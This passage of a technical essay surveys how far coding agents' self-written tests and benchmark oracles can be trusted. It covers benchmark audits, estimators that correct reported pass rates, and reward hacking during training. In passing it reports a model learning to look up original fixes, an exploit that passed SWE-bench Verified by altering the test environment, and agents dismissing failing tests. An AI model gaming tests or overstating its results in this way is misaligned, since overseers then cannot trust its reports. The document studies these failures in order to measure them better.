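Hidden test:  "␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1"
```

An agent that follows the prompt fails the oracle's check. If the agent had copied the prompt's example into its own test, that test would pass, and a study would count the pass as a false acceptance even though the test matched the task exactly.

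This is OpenAI's audit of another company's benchmark, on which OpenAI's models compete. OpenAI published it on 8 July 2026 and released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes. On the other hand, OpenAI had to retract its own advice, and others had already found similar problems. The LessWrong post, published the day after OpenAI's recommendation in February, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, which mostly found tests that check too little.

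Datacurve, the maker of a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, also ran an audit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge every patch. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. (The article does not say what each percentage is a share of.)

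A language model is a questionable reference for such a comparison. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model acting as judge matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 computer-use tasks, while a verifier written in code matched them on 113. But the judge behind the 24% figure did not often disagree with DeepSWE's tests, so its own mistakes probably don't account for most of that figure, unless DeepSWE's tasks are much easier to judge. The audits support the claim that many SWE-Bench Pro tasks are faulty, but they differ on whether its tests are more often too strict or too lenient.

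### What maintainers would merge

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR replaced the automated grader with four people who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or send back. The four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The SWE-bench Verified grader had passed 265 of these patches and failed 31.

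The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They did not know which patches came from people, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points without it. These differences imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the automated grader and about 23% would have been merged, or about 33% after dividing by 0.68.

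The 24 points do not measure how often the grader accepts incorrect code, because maintainers consider more than correctness. They could reject a patch for not solving the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. A patch that returns the right result for every input can still be rejected for its quality, and GPT-5's patches had more quality problems than those of the Claude models.

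Some rejections concerned behaviour, so the grader had also missed real faults. However, the maintainers had no automated tests to run and judged mostly by reading. The agents also had only one attempt at each patch, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that agents are unable to write mergeable patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

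The adjustment is also uncertain because, as METR acknowledges, reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches. If they did, 68% is too high for unrecognised patches, and the true adjusted difference is smaller than 24 points.

METR counted every patch that failed the automated grader as one the maintainers would reject. To check this, it had them review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. That seems to conflict with an earlier OpenAI audit of the same benchmark. OpenAI reports in *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量前沿程式設計能力* (2026), the Chinese version of its February announcement, that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

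Both results can be right. OpenAI audited only the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. A faulty test also rejects only correct solutions that don't match what it checks for, and many of the patches METR checked were probably wrong anyway. The sample of 27 issues is also small, and a rate of one in 27 has a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 19%.

### A correct fix that failed, and wrong fixes that passed

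Le and colleagues at Northwestern University studied security patches using 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they have a *proof of concept* (an input that triggers the fault) and the tests that developers added when they fixed it.

One of the bugs was in Fiber, a web framework for Go. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the root cause and fixed it. It then rewrote an existing test in `ctx_test.go` to cover the new behaviour, as instructed, and imported a package the test needed.

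The developers had changed the same test and added the same import line. The benchmark stored their version as a *diff*, a list of changes to specific lines of the original file. Because the agent had already altered those lines, Git could not apply any of the diff. The developers' new test never ran, and the benchmark recorded the agent's patch as a failure, although Le and colleagues judged it equivalent to the official fix.

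An agent that made the same fix without writing a test would have passed, so this kind of error penalises agents for testing their own work. It could also distort comparisons between agents that write tests and agents that don't. Such clashes occurred in up to about 32% of cases in a complete run. The share of correct fixes lost this way must be smaller, because some of those patches would have failed anyway. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before adding the developers' tests. They also recommend that when a test could not run, it be reported as a pipeline error rather than a bad patch.

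Their study also documents the opposite error, in which tests accept a faulty fix. PHP's function `range()` crashed on the input `range(9.9, [])`. One possible fix adds a check to the part of the code that crashed and raises an error if either argument is not a string. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the test that PHP's developers added with their own fix exposes the problem.

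With Claude Opus 4.7, 101 of the 112 patches stopped the crash, but 33 of those 101 failed the developers' tests. A benchmark that checked only whether the crash stopped would have counted all 33 as successes. *PatchBench* (2026) raises the same concern about SEC-bench, where GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of 300 tasks when patches are checked against a single crashing input. Some of that score may also come from official patches that the model memorised.

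The developers' tests can also be wrong. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some may be incomplete or too narrow, so the 33 failures may include a few acceptable patches.

### Settling a disagreement

Someone who finds that an agent's tests and an oracle disagree can work through four steps.

1. **Reproduce both verdicts.** Run both graders several times on exactly the code that the agent submitted, and check that the tests really ran. Then run the oracle on the reference solution and on the original, unfixed program. If it fails the first, passes the second or changes its verdict between identical runs, suspect the oracle or its environment.
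2. **Find the input that separates them.** Reduce the disagreement to one input, and write down what the code returns, what the agent's test expects and what the oracle expects.
3. **Compare that input with the task text.** Work out what the text requires for this case, including any documentation and existing code that the agent received.
4. **Assign the fault** to the code, the self-written test, the oracle or the specification. More than one of them can be at fault.

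For the median function from the first section, the separating input is `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. The fault depends on the task text and on who expected what:

| Task asks for | Code returns | Agent's test expects | Oracle expects | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two middle values | 3 | (no such test) | 2.5 | Code, and a gap in the agent's tests |
| Mean of the two middle values | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | Self-written test |
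| Mean of the two middle values | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | Oracle |
| "A middle value" | 3 | 3 | 2 | Specification or oracle |

In the last row, the text allows both 2 and 3. If the person who set the task needed the lower value, the specification should have said so. If either value would do, the oracle is too strict. The input and the text don't show which is the case, so someone has to ask the person who set the task. OpenAI's categories of "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts" overlap in the same way, which may be one reason its two reviews sometimes differed on the category.

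The real cases differ mainly in where the procedure stops. In the Open Library task, any table-of-contents entry is a separating input, and the prompt's example shows that the oracle is wrong. The separating input for the PHP patch is `range(9.9, '0')`, where the code is wrong because it departs from PHP's intended behaviour. The Fiber case stops at the first step because the developers' new test did not run.

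A controlled change helps when the first step is inconclusive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running the same code with a different harness or environment and checking whether it still fails. In the Fiber case, restoring the original test file before applying the developers' diff would let their tests run on the agent's fix. If the failure then disappears, the fault was in the grading.

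*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) instructs its AI judges to look for the first failure when several things went wrong, and to treat the final error as a symptom. If the grader was wrong, the judges must not shift the blame to the model just because the model handled the situation clumsily.

The procedure begins with a disagreement, so it misses faulty code that both the agent's tests and the oracle pass. Planting faults, as Shi and colleagues did with the corrupted numbers, can reveal such cases.

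### How well do people and models agree on the cause?

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had people judge why coding agents had failed tasks on a software engineering benchmark, mainly whether the agent was at fault or the task was defective. A task could be defective because of, for example, an ambiguous specification, an unreliable test or a broken environment. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.929. A second version of the work, with the same title, covers 158 annotated cases from two benchmarks and reports a human kappa above 0.84.

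Hu and colleagues also built AutoTriage, in which a language model investigates each failure. They tried three models with three levels of access: the text of the record only, the files as well, or a sandbox for running code and tests. The sandbox helped some models more than others. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833, about 90% of the human figure of 0.929. If there were only two possible causes, each equally common, kappas of 0.929 and 0.833 would correspond to matching verdicts on about 96% and 92% of cases.

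The weaker models were biased towards blaming the task, and they produced plausible defences of the agent instead of finding what had gone wrong. This matters for agents that interpret their own failures, as those in FeatureArc did when they dismissed a failing test.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the attributions are right, because two people can share a misreading just as an agent's code and tests can. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says of another set of failure labels that agreement shows people can reproduce the labels, but not that the labels identify the true cause. It adds that combining several automated readers does not by itself make an attribution reliable. In the system it describes, the pipeline can gather evidence and propose a cause, but it cannot make the final decision on whether the task or the agent was at fault. The record keeps the pipeline's proposal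 separate from the signed decision.

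## How far can a reported score be trusted when the two disagree?

If an agent reports that 65% of its programs passed its own tests, an oracle might pass 60% of them, or 20%. The reported rate, *q*, counts both the correct programs and the wrong ones that the agent's tests pass. With *p* for the oracle's pass rate and *s* and *f* for the shares of correct and wrong programs that the agent's tests pass,

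*q* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

The right-hand side equals *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*), so subtracting *f* and dividing by *s* − *f* gives the oracle's rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers, and it applies equally to an agent's tests. In the batch of 1,000 programs from the section on measurement, *q* is 0.88, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.60. The formula gives 0.28 / 0.35, or 80%, which matches the oracle's rate.

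The reported rate changes less than the true one. On the harder tasks in that section, the oracle's rate fell from 80% to 30%, but the agent would have reported a fall from 88% to 70.5%.

A reader who knows *s* but not *f* can conclude only that *p* is at most *q*/*s*. If *s* is 0.95, a reported score of 65% is consistent with any oracle rate from 0% to 68%.

### When the correction becomes unstable

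The formula divides by *s* − *f*, so it magnifies small errors when *s* and *f* are close. An error of one percentage point in *q* changes the result by 2.9 points if *s* − *f* is 0.35, and by 25 points if it is 0.04, as in FeatureArc. The formula magnifies errors in *s* and *f* in the same way. Drawing on earlier work in epidemiology, Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected rate is proportional to 1/(*s* − *f*)².

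In FeatureArc, the last test run passed in 84% of the attempts with a clear result, *s* was 0.86 and *f* was 0.82. These rounded figures give a corrected rate of 50%, close to the actual 51.5%. The corrected rate would be 60% if *f* were 0.81, and 33% if it were 0.83. FeatureArc had too many labelling errors for anyone to measure *f* that precisely.

When *s* equals *f*, the agent reports the same rate whatever the oracle's rate is, so the reported rate cannot be corrected. This always happens with an agent that submits only after its tests pass, because *q*, *s* and *f* are all 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite case in a commercial system, where a language-model judge reported a rate of 0% for the problems it was supposed to find. The paper concludes that readers cannot bound the true rate from that figure without independent human labels.

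### A worse model with a higher reported score

Here are two invented models whose tests accept correct programs equally often but differ in how many wrong ones they let through:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's pass rate, *p* | 60% | 50% |
| *s* | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *f* | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Correct programs that pass the model's tests | 57% | 47.5% |
| Wrong programs that pass the model's tests | 8% | 35% |
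| Reported pass rate, *q* | 65% | 82.5% |

Model B is ten points worse, but its reported score is 17.5 points higher. Its reported score would be higher for any *f* above 0.35. This can happen without cheating if Model B writes weaker tests. Similarly, among the Atari agents, GPT-5.5 had higher self-scores than Gemini-3-Flash but fewer points.

The correction restores the right order if it uses each model's own error rates, giving 0.45 / 0.75 = 60% for Model A and 0.125 / 0.25 = 50% for Model B. Measuring the error rates only for Model A and using them for both would put Model B at 83%. Using the average *f* of 0.45 for both would give 40% for Model A and 75% for Model B. Both shortcuts wrongly put Model B ahead, and by a wider margin than the raw scores did.

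Fiedler found the same failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
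| Corrected, one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, *s* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The shared correction turned a true lead of 5 points into an apparent deficit of 33, with an interval that excludes zero. Using separate error rates avoids that false certainty, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful. In mathematics, *s* − *f* was 0.40 for Qwen and 0.52 for Gemma, and the interval for the difference between them included zero. A check of whether the error rates carried over would have given no clear warning, yet the shared correction still produced an apparent difference where there was almost none.

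Error rates measured on one task set may also not hold on another, because *f* may rise with difficulty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies error rates from a small labelled set to 65,704 pairs of review comments, including pairs written by two human reviewers, although the labelled set contained no such pairs. The paper calls this transfer "a plausible but untested assumption".

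*q*, *s* and *f* must also use the same unit. If *q* is a share of programs, *s* and *f* must be shares of programs, not of individual assertions. *Catching One in Five* acknowledges that one of its illustrations mixes units in this way.

### Grading a random subset with the oracle

A more direct method is to run the oracle on a random sample of the agent's programs and measure how far the agent's verdicts are off on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for scientists who have many cheap predictions and a few expensive measurements. For a pass rate, count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0:

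corrected rate = (average self-verdict on the other programs) − (average of self-verdict minus oracle verdict in the sample)

Suppose Model A writes 10,400 programs and someone picks 400 of them at random for the oracle. To keep the numbers simple, the sample matches Model A's rates exactly:

| | Oracle passes | Oracle fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's tests pass | 228 | 32 | 260 |
| Model A's tests fail | 12 | 128 | 140 |
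| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Model A's tests wrongly pass 32 of the 400 programs and wrongly fail 12, so they overstate the pass rate by 20/400, or 5 percentage points. They pass 65% of the other 10,000 programs, so the corrected rate is 65 − 5 = 60%.

The uncertainty has two parts, one from each average. The variance of the difference is 44/400 − 0.05² = 0.1075, and the variance of the self-verdict is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The standard error is therefore

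√(0.1075/400 + 0.2275/10,000) ≈ 0.017

and the 95% interval is 60% ± 3.3 points. The 400 oracle verdicts on their own would give 60% ± 4.8. To get down to 3.3 points without the self-verdicts, someone would have to run the oracle on about 820 programs.

The method makes no assumption about *s* and *f* because it measures the average error on the programs in question, but it does require a random sample. If a developer picks the programs that look suspicious, the average difference will be wrong for the rest. Several attempts at one task also tend to succeed or fail together, so the interval has to be calculated with the task as the unit. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method independently and found that, with a suitable sample, the intervals contained the true value as often as they should. An older method in the same comparison did so only under very strong assumptions.

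The same procedure works for an average score, such as the share of runtime saved, as long as every sampled program has an oracle score, as in *Accelerate Bench*.

For Model B, the correction gives the right answer with a *wider* interval than the oracle sample alone, ±5.1 points compared with ±4.9. Its verdicts are wrong so often that they add more noise than information. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the self-verdicts a weight λ:

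corrected rate = (oracle's pass rate in the sample) + λ × (self-reported rate on the other programs − self-reported rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the self-verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the weight that minimises the variance. For *n* programs with both verdicts and *N* others with only the self-verdict, it is

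λ = *N*/(*N* + *n*) × *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

so it shrinks to zero as *s* approaches *f*. With their variance formulas, the same 400 and 10,000 programs give these 95% margins, in percentage points:

| | *s* − *f* | Oracle sample alone | λ = 1 | Best λ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | ±4.8 | ±3.3 | ±3.1 (λ = 0.76) | ±4.2 |
| Model B | 0.25 | ±4.9 | ±5.1 | ±4.6 (λ = 0.42) | ±14.4 |
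| A model with FeatureArc's rates | 0.04 | ±4.9 | ±6.0 | ±4.9 (λ = 0.07) | ±91 |

In the last row, 10,000 self-verdicts narrow the interval by less than a hundredth of a point. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the best λ multiplies the interval's width by about √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts. That correlation is 0.77 for Model A, 0.33 for Model B and 0.05 with FeatureArc's rates. If an agent submits only after its tests pass, its self-verdict is always 1 and adds no information, so the correction returns exactly the oracle's pass rate in the sample.

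The ranges in the Rogan-Gladen column are so wide because that method uses the 400 oracle verdicts only to estimate *s* and *f*, although they could also be used to estimate *p* directly. There is little reason to use the method with a random sample, but it is still useful when the labelled programs are chosen another way, for example when they are reference solutions and copies with planted faults. The corrected rate then depends on which faults were planted. With *s* at 0.95 and a reported rate of 65%, the two false acceptance rates from *Bounded Loops*, 0% and 23.3%, would give corrected rates of 68% and 58%.

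With separate samples of 400, the λ = 1 correction puts Model A ahead of Model B by 10 ± 6 points, so a few hundred oracle verdicts per model are enough to reverse the wrong ranking. Corrections can be less accurate on real data. On the biology questions, Fiedler's weighted correction correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true lead of 4.8.

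### When the oracle is wrong too

All of these methods estimate how many programs the oracle would pass. If the oracle is wrong, running it on more programs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the oracle's errors.

The damage is hardest to see when the agent's tests and the oracle make the same mistake. Take 1,000 programs, of which 500 are truly correct. The oracle passes all 500 and also 100 of the wrong ones. The agent's tests pass 475 of the correct programs and 200 of the wrong ones, so the true *s* is 0.95 and the true *f* is 0.40. The agent's 200 wrong passes might include all 100 of the oracle's, or only 40 of them, as they would if the mistakes were unrelated:

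| | Same mistakes | Unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| *s*, measured against the oracle | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| *f*, measured against the oracle | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| *s* − *f* (true value 0.55) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Corrected pass rate (true value 50%) | 60% | 60% |

The corrected rate is ten points too high in both columns. The shared mistakes also raise the agreement rate and make the agent's tests look better than they are, so a reader would trust the 60% more when the tests don't reveal the oracle's errors.

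An oracle that is too strict distorts the numbers in the other direction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed the roughly three tests supplied with each exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, but failed a larger set of about a hundred generated tests. Under written rules with human adjudication, only about 48% of these programs were confirmed to be wrong, so counting every disagreement as a false acceptance would have roughly doubled the confirmed number. The confirmed share was 45% and 63% for two other model families.

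Agreement among a majority of programs does not settle whether the generated tests or the "correct" labels are wrong. When generated tests reject many solutions labelled "correct", *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) points out that either the tests are wrong or the solutions share a bug that the original tests missed. Some of the generated tests it examined expected programs to handle inputs outside the specification. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for one kind of error, counting a passing patch as wrong only if two language models label it incorrect and a runnable counterexample confirms it. That standard prevents correct patches from being counted as wrong, but it will miss faults that both models overlook.

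### What happens when the verdict becomes a training reward

Developers also use test results to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The experiments below used supplied graders, not agents' own tests, to provide the reward, so their results concern false acceptance in general.

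The closest evidence for coding agents comes from the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*. The team trained a version of Qwen-Turbo on repairs to real software, with the tests as the reward. A second training run added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. The published averages over three versions of SWE-bench give these pass rates:

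| | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passes, but the monitor flags the attempt | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passes without a flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |

On the test results alone, the model trained without the monitor scores nearly 8 points higher. Without the flagged attempts, it scores 20 points lower, and the same reversal occurs on all three benchmarks. During the unmonitored run, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the unflagged rate fell sharply.

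The same monitor supplied the penalty and defined what counts as clean, so the trained model may partly have learned to avoid what the monitor detects. The monitor can also flag a correct patch or leave a wrong one unflagged. An independent review of the final patches would show how much of the 20 points is real.

The pass rate alone cannot reveal such a change. In a simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the grader's acceptance rate and the share of correct answers rose together at first, but then that share fell while the acceptance rate kept rising. The paper also constructs three different accounts of which answers were correct, all of which fit the same training record.

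*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score a program can compute exactly. A security policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and a 4-billion-parameter model names the features behind each decision. The oracle has access to every minimal set of features that settles the decision, so it can penalise both missing and unnecessary reasons. The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against one flawed grader at a time while recording the oracle's score. Before training, the model's true score on 96 held-out cases was 0.731.

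| Grader used as the reward | Its own score at the end of training | True score on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| The exact oracle (two runs) | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores superfluous reasons (two runs) | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability (two runs) | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing (two runs) | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |

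In two runs, the grader that ignored superfluous reasons gave near-perfect scores while the model got worse. The model came to name about eight features on average, up from five or six. With the grader that checked only the decision, nearly every attempt soon got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

The grader with the missing rule scored the model's work much too low, yet training against it worked about as well as training against the oracle. This kind of training depends mostly on how explanations are ranked, and the grader still usually ranked the better explanation higher. Arunkumar and colleagues had checked the graders' rankings before training, using prepared explanations. The grader that ignored superfluous reasons ranked the worse of two explanations higher 21% of the time, compared with about 2% or 4% for a grader with a missing rule, depending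 on the rule.

The size of the harm did not replicate. In the original runs, training on the grader that ignored superfluous reasons gave a true score 0.218 points lower than training on the oracle. In ten runs with different software and settings, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096 points, and in seven of them it was more than twice its standard error. The models were small and the task was not coding, so the experiment is better evidence for the effect's direction than for its size.

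Graders with the same overall error rate can have very different effects on training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums with decimals and added errors to an exact grader. Random errors slowed learning but left the final result nearly unchanged. When the grader accepted every answer close to the right one, it soon accepted nearly all of the models' wrong answers, and the models levelled off below the accuracy they reached with the exact grader. When it accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the models levelled off with one word, but their accuracy fell almost to zero with another. Some graders that caused a collapse had accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A value of *f* measured before training is therefore a poor guide to *f* afterwards.

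Zhang's experiment with the Python exercises found much less harm. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises, five times with the few original tests as the reward and five times with the larger generated set. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher on held-out exercises (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7). The share of false acceptances did not grow during training, so the model apparently kept making its old mistakes and did not learn to exploit the tests. A stronger model or a longer run might find more to exploit, as Qwen-Turbo seems to have done.

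False rejections also affect training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* notes that if the tests reject every reasonable patch for a task, the model learns nothing from that task. If they reject only some, training favours the patches that happen to match details not stated in the task.

### What a score report should state

A reader can judge a reported score, and often correct it, if the report includes the following.

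- **Who wrote the checks.** This covers the reference solutions and tests behind them, during training as well as in use. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of PyTester, which writes tests from a description alone but learned to do so from rewards that ran a reference solution.
- **What the agent could see, change and query.** The report should give the number of queries too. Zhang and colleagues, in the *Veritas* paper, cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving a single task, because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent's patch could modify.
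- **Both pass rates, on the same outputs.** *SpecBench* (2026) does this for supplied tests, with one suite that the agent can see and another that combines the same features in hidden tests.
- **The two-by-two counts.** The report should also explain how someone chose the outputs and whether the agent submitted only after its own tests passed. If it corrects the score, it should name the method and the source of *s* and *f*.
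- **Missing verdicts, and the rule for scoring them.** In FeatureArc, the last test run passed in 73.8% of all attempts, or 84.1% of those with a clear result. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives zero for a failed build, a missing test case or a timeout. This stops an agent from passing by preventing tests from running, but it also charges the agent for faults in the grading, so readers need the number of such cases.
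- **The number of runs, and what the interval covers.** A single run would have hidden the seven-issue difference between Sengupta's two nearly identical configurations. Fiedler recommends stating whether an interval reflects the choice of tasks, the labelled sample, repeated runs or a combination.

For Model B, such a report could be short: "The model wrote its own tests and could not see, change or query the oracle. It submitted every program, whether or not the program passed those tests. Of 10,000 programs, 82.5% passed them. We ran the oracle on a random sample of 400 other programs: 190 passed both the model's tests and the oracle, 140 passed only the model's tests, 10 passed only the oracle and 60 failed both. No verdicts were missing. The corrected pass rate, estimated using PPI++ with one run per task, is 50% ± 4.6 points. The interval covers uncertainty from the choice of tasks."
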